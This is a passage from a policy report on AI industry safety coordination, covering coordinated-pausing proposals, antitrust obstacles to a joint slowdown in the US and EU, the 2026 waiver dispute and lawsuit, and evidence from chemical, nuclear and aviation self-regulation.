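The second, fourth and fifth of these raise R, lower T and lower P, and each change makes the condition above easier to satisfy. The paper's remedies included correcting exaggerated beliefs about the race, joint research, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding high standards. The Forum later took up joint research, but oversight would do more to raise p.

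Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and tell the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would then analyse the danger, take precautions, and resume only once they had met agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in how developers would be held to it. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily, and public pressure is the only sanction. In the second, they sign a mutual agreement. In the third, they all hire the same auditor to test their models. In the strongest, the law requires them to test and pause. A shared auditor would raise the chance of detecting violations, and a law could add penalties and bind companies that never signed. Alaga and Schuett considered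 the scheme promising but named antitrust law as a particular obstacle.

The scheme also gives developers a reason to choose easy tests or search less hard for dangerous capabilities, because a failed test will stop their own work. A monitor would therefore have to check the quality of the tests as well as whether everyone had paused.

### Free riders and companies outside the body

A free rider benefits from a joint effort without contributing to it. In an industry safety body, a company might read every warning from its rivals and send none of its own. The others can respond by withholding their warnings, but they cannot withhold benefits such as public trust in the industry or legislators' reluctance to regulate it, which careful and careless companies share. This is one reason weaker performers may join to improve their reputation, as happened in the chemical industry.

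Companies outside the body weaken an agreement even between members that would otherwise have kept it, because outsiders can take customers while the members wait. Suppose that losing customers reduces the reward for mutual compliance from 3 to 2. The lowest discount factor at which a member complies then rises from 0.50 to 0.75 when detection is certain, and from 0.83 to 0.94 when p is 0.2.

Membership of the Forum is a poor guide to which companies would join a stricter agreement. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, was not a member in June 2026, but Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, posting that "Dario is right", according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). His post did not commit his company to anything. Meta is a member, but ETV Bharat reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide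 coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should be responsible for its own products.

All six Forum members are American. A Chinese developer would have little reason to trust inspectors chosen by its American rivals, and vice versa. Holland & Knight lists export controls and trade secrets among the legal problems for companies that want to coordinate their pace of development, and both problems would get worse if the agreement included Chinese developers. Such an agreement would therefore almost certainly need both governments to be involved.

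Open-weights developers, many of them Chinese, pose a further difficulty because nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them, and users can remove the safeguards. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Punishment in the repeated game works by influencing later behaviour, so it does little about an irreversible release. If an open-weights model can do what an attacker wants, the attack can go ahead even if every Forum member's model refuses to help.

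The members' lead over outsiders therefore limits how long they can delay without falling behind. If the best outside developer is six months behind, the members can delay together for three months and stay ahead, but they would lose the lead if they delayed for nine. An agreement can still help even if outsiders don't join it. Better precautions at OpenAI would have reduced the risk of the Hugging Face attack whatever other developers were doing. So outsiders mostly limit an agreement's adequacy, and additionality is still possible.

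### What US antitrust law forbids

The repeated game above is also the textbook model of a price-fixing cartel. The algebra is the same whether the companies promise to finish their tests or to keep prices high, and in both cases the members have to detect and punish cheating. The monitoring and penalties that make a safety agreement credible can therefore also make it look like a cartel, so the legal difference has to come from what the companies have agreed to do.

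Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, which courts read to mean unreasonable restraints. It applies only to agreements between separate companies. A company that decides alone to delay its model does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals do the same, although a court may infer an agreement from how the companies behaved and what they told each other.

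Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show harm to competition. The companies can then point to benefits for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefits. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses, and the government can prosecute serious violations as crimes.

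Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than it might seem. The National Society of Professional Engineers had a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price for contracts, and it argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to accept a defence that rested on competition itself being harmful. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of experts' opinions, argued that the case may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all. AI companies that justified an agreement not to race by saying that the race is dangerous would be making an argument close to the engineers'. They would have a stronger defence if they could show that their agreement improved the market, for example by giving customers test results that they could compare.

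Sharing information is not in itself illegal. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that their statement covered technical material, such as attack signatures and defenses, not prices, output, costs or business plans. The table applies that distinction to AI, from lowest risk to highest.

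| What the companies do | Position under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone to delay a model | Lawful, unless evidence points to a hidden agreement |
| They exchange flaws, attack methods and fixes | Low risk, by analogy with the 2014 statement |
| They write common tests and standards | Usually defensible, but riskier if the standard shuts out competitors |
| They discuss release dates, training budgets or the capabilities of future models | Risky, because these are competitive secrets and could help them coordinate |
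| They agree to slow development or delay releases | Riskiest, because a plaintiff can call it a limit on output or innovation |

The Forum's information-sharing agreement mostly belongs in the second row, but it also covers "capabilities of concern", and Mondaq places discussions of model capabilities closer to the competitive line. A warning that a model can help make a pathogen serves safety, but it also gives rivals some information about how good the model is. The Forum can reduce the risk by limiting what such a warning contains and who at each company may read it.

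Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. No court appears to have decided whether to judge a slowdown for safety reasons under the rule of reason or condemn it outright. That uncertainty alone may deter companies, because losing in court would be expensive.

### Ways to get permission, and the rules in Europe

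A company can reduce the uncertainty by describing its plan to the Justice Department and asking for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers advisory opinions for a similar purpose. A letter does not grant an exemption, so the department can change its mind and private plaintiffs can still sue, though courts may find the agencies' guidance persuasive, according to Mondaq. The department also reviews only proposed conduct, so a letter could not approve talks that companies have already held.

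The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses if the participants have notified the government. It gives similar protection to standards bodies that are open and balanced and allow appeals, but not to the companies that take part in them. A small, closed group might not qualify, and Holland & Knight concludes that the existing protections are only partial.

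In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes limiting "technical development". A joint slowdown fits that description almost word for word. The companies could still defend it by showing that it meets four conditions:

- it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress
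- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit
- it restricts competition no more than necessary
- it leaves substantial competition in place

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case shows that an agreement about technology can break EU competition law even if the rivals never discuss prices. It is a poor guide to how the Commission would treat an agreement that made products safer, because this one kept products dirtier.

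Some safety agreements need less permission under competition law than others. Companies could give their secrets to a shared auditor instead of to each other, and each could release a model once it passed the tests instead of on an agreed date. This would remove much of the legally risky communication between rivals, though an auditor that told every company to pause could become the channel for an unlawful agreement. A law requiring the pause would avoid this problem because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with one another.

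### The waiver dispute of 2026

US antitrust agencies were already reconsidering the rules for cooperation between competitors. They had withdrawn their general guidelines in December 2024, and on 23 February 2026 they asked for public comment on new guidance. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, welcomed the inquiry and argued that collaboration in AI could help competition. Felstead wrote in March that policymakers already had the tools to permit safety collaboration. A joint pause was harder to defend. When Anthropic raised the possibility of one in June, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent it.

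On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower development. He thought AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The argument for a waiver is that companies will avoid even lawful cooperation if they fear a lawsuit. Anthropic had earlier made a milder request, asking regulators for guidance on which kinds of coordination were allowed.

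OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said two days after the essay that the company would not wait for an exemption. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, then disclosed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks, and said the three companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety. He cited airlines as competitors that help each other with safety. OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less than it seems. Lehane was defending talks about safety, which are probably lawful if the companies keep commercial plans out of them. Amodei also wanted the industry to slow down, and an agreement to do that is much harder to defend legally.

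FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded on 15 September with what he described as a personal opinion: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors. Ferguson argued that new regulations would keep challengers out, while an exemption would let the incumbents stop competing with each other. That is a sound reason to look at the two requests together, but it doesn't establish that the companies' fears are insincere, and a real danger could justify rules that also suit incumbents.

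Two officials from the previous administration were also sceptical, so the scepticism was not simply partisan. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who had led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products, and that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. Kanter's claim holds for a flaw that a company can fix on its own, but it is weaker for a race in which each company may be cutting its testing because the others are. Khan's approach might help there even without an agreement, since a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes gains less by cutting its testing.

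Stanley Woodward, then in charge of antitrust at the Justice Department, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cyber guidance to cover AI threats. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, but Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that none had asked for one. On 7 October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. This goes well beyond the narrow waiver for conversations that Amodei had described.

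Outside experts mostly preferred guidance to an exemption. The Chamber of Commerce's contributors commonly favoured business review letters or advisory opinions, and one cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose its own contributors, so they were not a representative sample, but one might have expected them to be friendlier to an exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies had more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggested. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

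As of early December, the government does not appear to have granted an exemption or issued antitrust guidance on AI safety. The Justice Department published a memo on AI on 3 December, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes advice on companies' internal controls and how prosecutors will judge them, with nothing on cooperation between rivals. Informal assurances may not last, because the Antitrust Division's leadership has been changing. It had an acting head in April and Woodward in September, and Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that President Trump nominated a third person, Adam Candeub, in July.

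### Is it a cartel?

The day after Amodei's essay, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, as CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but objected to a small group of companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

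A cartel usually restricts output so that its members can charge more. Competitors outside it tend to benefit because they can sell to the customers it leaves unserved. Similarly, if the leading developers merely slowed down, Cohere would have a chance to catch up. Gomez's complaint therefore makes more sense as one about exclusion, where large companies write tests that only large companies can afford to pass. Cohere has an interest in lighter rules, but exclusion is a real danger and would count against a body under the net effect test. Admitting smaller developers to the rule-making and keeping the tests affordable would answer much of the objection.

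By contrast, a slowdown harms customers even if every developer joins. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, which US antitrust law generally allows competitors to do together.

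The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests almost entirely on public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance. The complaint uses the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. It does not allege that their safety concerns are fake.

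The plaintiffs still have to prove that an agreement existed. Executives who publicly favour slowing down have not necessarily promised each other anything, and the weeks of private talks may have concerned only safety methods, though the plaintiffs could investigate those talks if the case proceeds. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. That ruling did not decide whether there was an unlawful agreement. Friendlier guidance from the Justice Department would not end the lawsuit, because it would bind neither the plaintiffs nor the court.

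## What happened when other industries policed themselves?

OpenAI's policy chief cited airlines as rivals that cooperate on safety, and they have done so for decades. Chemical makers and nuclear operators also set up safety bodies, each after a disaster. The three industries differed in how much outsiders could see and in what happened to companies that fell short, so their records give a rough test of whether detection and penalties matter as much in practice as they do in the repeated game.

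### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies' reputations suffered too. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

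The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body (now the American Chemistry Council), responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects from emergency planning to the safe transport of chemicals. The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no results for them to reach. For example, members had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy this by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form.

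The association tightened its supervision slowly. At first, according to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, only a hired consultant knew how each member was doing. From 1996 the association gave the names of the laggards to a board committee, whose members urged those companies to do more. In June 2000 the board decided to rank members from 1 to 191 on some aspects of their performance and to circulate the ranking among them. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association maintained that it had never expelled anyone.

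### Did members pollute less?

Researchers could answer this because American factories above a certain size have had to report their yearly releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. King and Lenox used the reports from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, over the ten years to 1996. In 1990, 130 of those firms belonged to Responsible Care, and by 1996, 160 did. Members owned about a third of the plants.

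Simply adding up the pounds released would be misleading, because chemicals differ in toxicity and plants differ in size. To allow for toxicity, the study weighted each of 246 chemicals by the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency reporting. That is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. To allow for size, the study estimated what a plant with the same number of employees in the same line of business would normally emit that year:

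relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions predicted from sector and size

A plant with a positive score is dirtier than its peers. A company's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

Members started out dirtier than non-members. Relative to their sectors, they then improved more slowly than non-members by 0.045 units a year, about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter model, which removes permanent differences between companies by comparing each company with itself over time. However, that model's estimate is imprecise because it depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not make members improve faster than non-members.

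Over the same ten years, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, but most of the acceleration after 1990 came from companies outside the programme. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by about 2. Comparing the whole industry's emissions before and after the programme began would miss this difference and make the programme look very successful. One explanation in the study is that Responsible Care directed public attention towards companies that did not belong. If so, the programme helped reduce non-members' emissions, and comparing members with non-members understates its benefit.

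### Adverse selection in the data

The study is well known as evidence of adverse selection, the tendency of weaker performers to join a body to improve their reputation. In 1990, companies were more likely to belong if their plants emitted more than similar plants, or if they worked in a dirtier branch of the industry. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to belong, presumably because they had more reputation to lose.

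These figures are weaker evidence about motives than they look. Many of the dirty companies on the 1990 list had joined the association before the programme existed and had to adopt it as members, so they can't have joined to hide behind it. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They were also dirtier than their peers that stayed out, but so were the companies that left, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look worse than they were.

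The study shows that a group with a respectable name had more than its share of poor performers, but it doesn't show why. Whatever the reason, membership could mislead a customer or legislator who treats it as a sign of good conduct.

The Frontier Model Forum could have the opposite problem, because its admission criteria favour companies that are already careful. In both industries, the comparison has to account for which companies joined.

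Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to do this with instrumental variables. An instrumental variable affects whether a plant is in the programme but has no other effect on how much it pollutes. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the idea with the chemical company Dow. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Responsible Care then costs Dow less to join, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also enters the programme, for a reason unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. Comparing plants like this one with similar plants outside the programme should show the programme's own effect.

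The published study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable non-member plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so membership cancelled out about three and a half years of reductions.

The method works only if events at one plant don't directly affect the company's other plants. If Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest work to Louisiana, pollution in Louisiana would rise even if Responsible Care did nothing. The exact figure is therefore uncertain. Still, two teams using different methods looked for a reduction in pollution, and neither found one.

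Membership could plausibly make a company perform worse. King and Lenox compare it to informal insurance because, after a spill or in court, a member can say that it followed accepted industry practice. A company that feels protected may try less hard, which economists call moral hazard.

### Why the same programme may have prevented accidents

The two researchers who found an increase in pollution also studied workplace accidents, which the programme appeared to reduce. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. It counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, which employers had to report by law.

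In the raw figures, though, members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12, according to the slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. The benefit appears only after adjusting for how dangerous members' plants would have been anyway. This time the instrument was the share of a company's toxic releases that air-pollution law already required it to cut. A high share made joining cheaper but should have had no direct effect on explosions or falls. The table gives the resulting estimates for members' plants.

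| Type of accident | Yearly rate per 100 plants without the programme | Rate with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| Process failures, or breaches of rules related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

These numbers cannot all be right, because the accidents in the middle row are a subset of those in the top row and cannot happen more often. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated each row separately from few events (304 accidents in nearly 24,000 plant-years), and the errors are large enough to produce this impossible result. The reduction in all accidents was significant only at the 10% level, and the reduction in fatal accidents was not significant.

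A simpler method, which matches members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Members actually had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants, so this estimate implies a cut of about 30% from the 2.25 they would have had without the programme. Matching accounts only for differences the researchers could observe, so it would understate the benefit if members' plants were more dangerous in ways they couldn't observe. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, but the 69% estimate is not reliable. Even the smaller reduction would avoid about $180 million in losses a year.

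Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between the two outcomes to how much a company gained from each. An explosion brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can reduce the risk at fairly little expense by paying attention to safety. Responsible Care encouraged them to do so. Chief executives signed yearly reports, plants audited their own safety, and the heads of leading companies pressed laggards at regional meetings. Cutting toxic releases, by contrast, often required new equipment, and the law did not regulate several of the chemicals, so a company could spend a lot and gain little.

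Peer pressure worked better where members already had a reason to act. An AI body with similar powers would probably be better at getting companies to fix an embarrassing jailbreak than to postpone a profitable model.

### What outside certification changed

From 1994, members could volunteer for an outside check of their management systems. The team included a member of the local community, but Nash notes that it checked only whether a company had, for example, a plan for transport accidents, not whether the plan would work.

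In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, ran a cruder test by asking 192 facilities nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and that only 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

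The association approved compulsory third-party certification in 2002. Starting in 2005, members had to obtain certificates and renew them every three years, with the first round due by the end of 2007. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's response to the pollution research, that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes.

Andrew King, one of the researchers who had found no benefit, was optimistic about the reforms. He wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, his work with Michael Lenox had directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. He argued that effective programmes tend to have impartial checks, often by third parties, and some outside power to discipline members.

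Later studies found no clear benefit from the certificates. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, comparing members with non-members before and after certification became compulsory. It found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Neither result proves the effect was zero, but a large improvement would probably have shown up in at least one of the studies.

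In the 2014 draft, Li and colleagues also applied a method like the original accident study's to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant benefit from membership. Either the programme helped mainly in its early years, or non-members caught up.

Certification may have failed because the certifiers examined management practices rather than emissions, and a company can have excellent procedures without cutting its emissions. Enforcement may also have been too weak. King and Lenox had suggested that such programmes need explicit sanctions, administered by "informed outsiders". Certification brought in outsiders, but a company that met the paperwork requirements faced no new penalty for polluting.

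### Nuclear power: inspections with a regulator behind them

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. The operators believed that another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after that belief.

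Every couple of years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks to watch operators at work and examine training and maintenance. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. It presents its findings to the chief executive of the company that runs the plant. INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and keeps the rating from the public.

The ratings are shared within the industry. Rees describes yearly meetings at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives how each company had scored, so an executive with a failing plant had to sit there while his peers saw the result. The industry's mutual insurer also requires INPO membership as a condition of cover and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

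The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, backs up this system with its power to fine operators or shut plants down. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In the repeated game, the inspections make detection more likely, and the insurer and the regulator can penalise the offender without punishing everyone else.

### Peach Bottom

The best-documented test of the system is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to a committee of the board of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner. John Austin of Philadelphia Electric forwarded the letter to the NRC later that month, and it shows the private side of INPO's work almost step by step (Austin, 1988).

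INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" in December 1984 and told the company's two most senior executives. The inspectors returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant the lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were so defensive at the next meeting that he sent another letter. In April 1986 he met the two executives privately after operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Similar mistakes had already happened at other plants, but the company had not trained its operators on them.

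The regulator was losing patience too. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for violations caused by operators' errors, and described a pattern of inattention and complacency. In November the agency's chairman met the chief executive privately. Around the same time INPO inspected again, saw some improvement and raised the rating from 5 to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators had been sleeping on shift. The company's investigators later heard allegations that almost every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point in the preceding months. Witnesses also described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

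INPO's private pressure, including embarrassment in front of other chief executives, had therefore failed to change the company for more than two years. INPO's inspectors had correctly identified a management problem, but they had also raised the plant's rating less than five months before the shutdown.

INPO was more effective afterwards. It assembled a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery, which told the company's leaders that they were refusing to accept responsibility. Pate bypassed the executives and warned the board that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. In December 1987, he asked for the records of the internal investigation. The company resisted, and he had to insist that INPO had an inherent right to see them. The company replaced its top leadership in 1988, and the plant restarted in 1989.

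The board probably would not have listened so closely if the plant had still been running. The shutdown cost the company money every day, and only the NRC could end it. An AI body with inspectors like INPO's but no regulator like the NRC could have issued warnings like those of 1984 to 1986, but they might have been no more effective.

### How much of the improvement was INPO's work?

American nuclear plants became much more reliable. Around 1980 a typical reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year, and by the late 1990s this happened less than once a year. Output rose from under 60% of the plants' potential to about 90% in the early 2000s.

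How much of the improvement INPO caused is unknown. After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed new requirements for training, control rooms and emergency planning. Operators gained experience with plants that had been new in the 1970s, and owners closed some of the weaker ones. As states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, an idle reactor became more expensive for its owner. An unplanned shutdown signals a safety problem but also loses money, so owners had reason to prevent shutdowns even without INPO's oversight.

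INPO's complete membership is good for safety, but it also leaves researchers with no non-members to compare with the members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join such a programme at about the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify. A fair baseline would be an industry with the same regulator and commercial pressures but no INPO, and nobody has a reliable estimate of what that would have looked like.

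Rees judged INPO highly successful, and his account of how it worked makes some additional benefit likely. Companies let inspectors from rival plants watch their operators and tell their chief executives what was wrong, which they had not done before 1979. But his evidence is a detailed case study, which cannot support a numerical estimate like those for Responsible Care.

King and Lenox point out that INPO had other advantages over the chemical programme. It involved fewer companies, and regulation reduced competition between them. A utility in the 1980s usually had a local monopoly, so it lost no customers by teaching another utility how to run a reactor.

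### Aviation: a target announced in advance

In 1996 a ValuJet plane crashed in the Florida Everglades and TWA Flight 800 crashed off Long Island, killing 340 people in total. Early the next year a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. The government and the industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue that goal. Its members include airlines, aircraft manufacturers, unions, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines and manufacturers.

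The team's analysts study a type of crash, trace the events that led to it, and list measures that might have prevented it. They estimate how much each measure would reduce the risk and how practical it is, and CAST adopts the most promising ones. Members put these into practice, and the team then checks whether the risk has fallen.

Many crashes in the 1990s happened when a crew flew a sound aircraft into a hillside. One remedy was a cockpit system that compares the plane's position with a terrain map and warns the pilots in time to climb. The FAA required such systems under a rule that took full effect in 2005, so airlines could not save money by leaving them out. The FAA was on the team, so the experts who recommended safety measures included people who could make them compulsory.

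Fatality risk is easy to define. If one flight in 10 million crashes and the crash kills half the people on board, a passenger's risk is 1 in 20 million per flight. Airlines cannot conceal crashes, an independent federal agency investigates them, and the government counts the flights. Outsiders could therefore check CAST's report that it had cut the risk by 83% in about ten years. CAST then adopted another target, to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025.

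CAST did better on verifiability than either of the other bodies. Outsiders had proposed its goal before anyone knew the result, and the goal was demanding, unlike the sulphur protocol's 30% target.

But 83% is a before-and-after figure, so the team may not have caused all of the improvement. Aircraft and engines were getting better, accident rates were also falling in other countries, and some of the team's measures overlapped with rules the FAA might have imposed anyway. A few more or fewer crashes can also change the figure a lot. From February 2009, no American passenger airline had a major fatal crash for almost 16 years, until a collision over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people. Flying had carried some risk throughout those years, and the crash made it look more dangerous in 2025 than it was.

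A close partnership with the regulator has its own risks. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. CAST did not certify the plane, but the FAA's independence from industry turned out to matter as much as its cooperation. Both airlines were foreign, so a safety statistic limited to American carriers would exclude these deaths.

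### Which of these features AI developers have

The table sets the features of the three bodies against their results.

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Companies graded themselves, with an optional outside check | Regular inspections by staff from INPO and other plants | Public accident data and independent investigations |
| Sanctions | Peer pressure, and no acknowledged expulsions | Peer pressure and insurance costs | None of its own |
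| State backing | General safety and pollution law | A regulator that can fine operators and close plants | A regulator that is a member and can make measures compulsory |
| Shared fate | Strong, through the industry's reputation | Very strong, since one accident could threaten every plant | Strong, since crashes frighten passengers off flying |
| Measurable harm | Yes, for emissions and serious accidents | Partly, through unplanned shutdowns and other warning signs | Yes, as deaths per flight |
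| Result | No fall in pollution due to the programme, but probably fewer accidents in the early years | Large improvement, INPO's share unknown | Risk down by 83%, CAST's share unknown |

Three cases are too few to show which feature made self-regulation work. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the chemical industry, because only Responsible Care had enough non-members for researchers to measure its effect. INPO and CAST might look less impressive if researchers could test them the same way.

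The chemical companies in the table had a strong shared fate and harms that outsiders could measure, but their programme still failed on pollution. Outside verification was not enough either, at least in the form of certificates for management systems. Both bodies with better results had a regulator that could compel their members to act.

AI developers partly share one another's fate, as the reaction to the Hugging Face attack showed. But an AI company can also gain from a rival's embarrassment if customers switch to its model, whereas a utility in 1980 could not. The Forum has only six members, which should make peer pressure easier to apply, but some of the riskiest conduct may come from companies outside it, a problem INPO never had.

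Verification is patchy. Government institutes and outside firms test some models, but no joint body sends inspectors into each company for two weeks to watch how staff handle a dangerous result. The Forum has no published ratings, no fines and no equivalent of the utilities' insurer. Its members could create all of these without a law, though antitrust lawyers would want to review the details.

The Forum's members cannot create a regulator. No US agency licenses frontier models or has an established power to order one out of service, as the NRC has with reactors, and the White House pledge of September is voluntary. State and European laws impose some duties, but none of them backs the Forum as the NRC backed INPO.

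AI harm is also harder to count than emissions or crashes. Unplanned reactor shutdowns are common enough to show a trend and serious enough to help indicate the risk of a disaster, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent. Without one, even a body that copied INPO's inspections exactly would struggle to show that they were working.

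## Which outcomes should be measured, and how?

Deaths per flight and unplanned reactor shutdowns are good measures because people count them the same way every year. AI developers could provide comparable figures for most of what a safety body does without publishing working jailbreaks. Nearly all of these figures would measure members' conduct, since catastrophes are too rare to be a useful measure.

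### Indicators for each function

A safety body may share warnings, set standards, pay for research and track incidents. The table gives at least one indicator for each.

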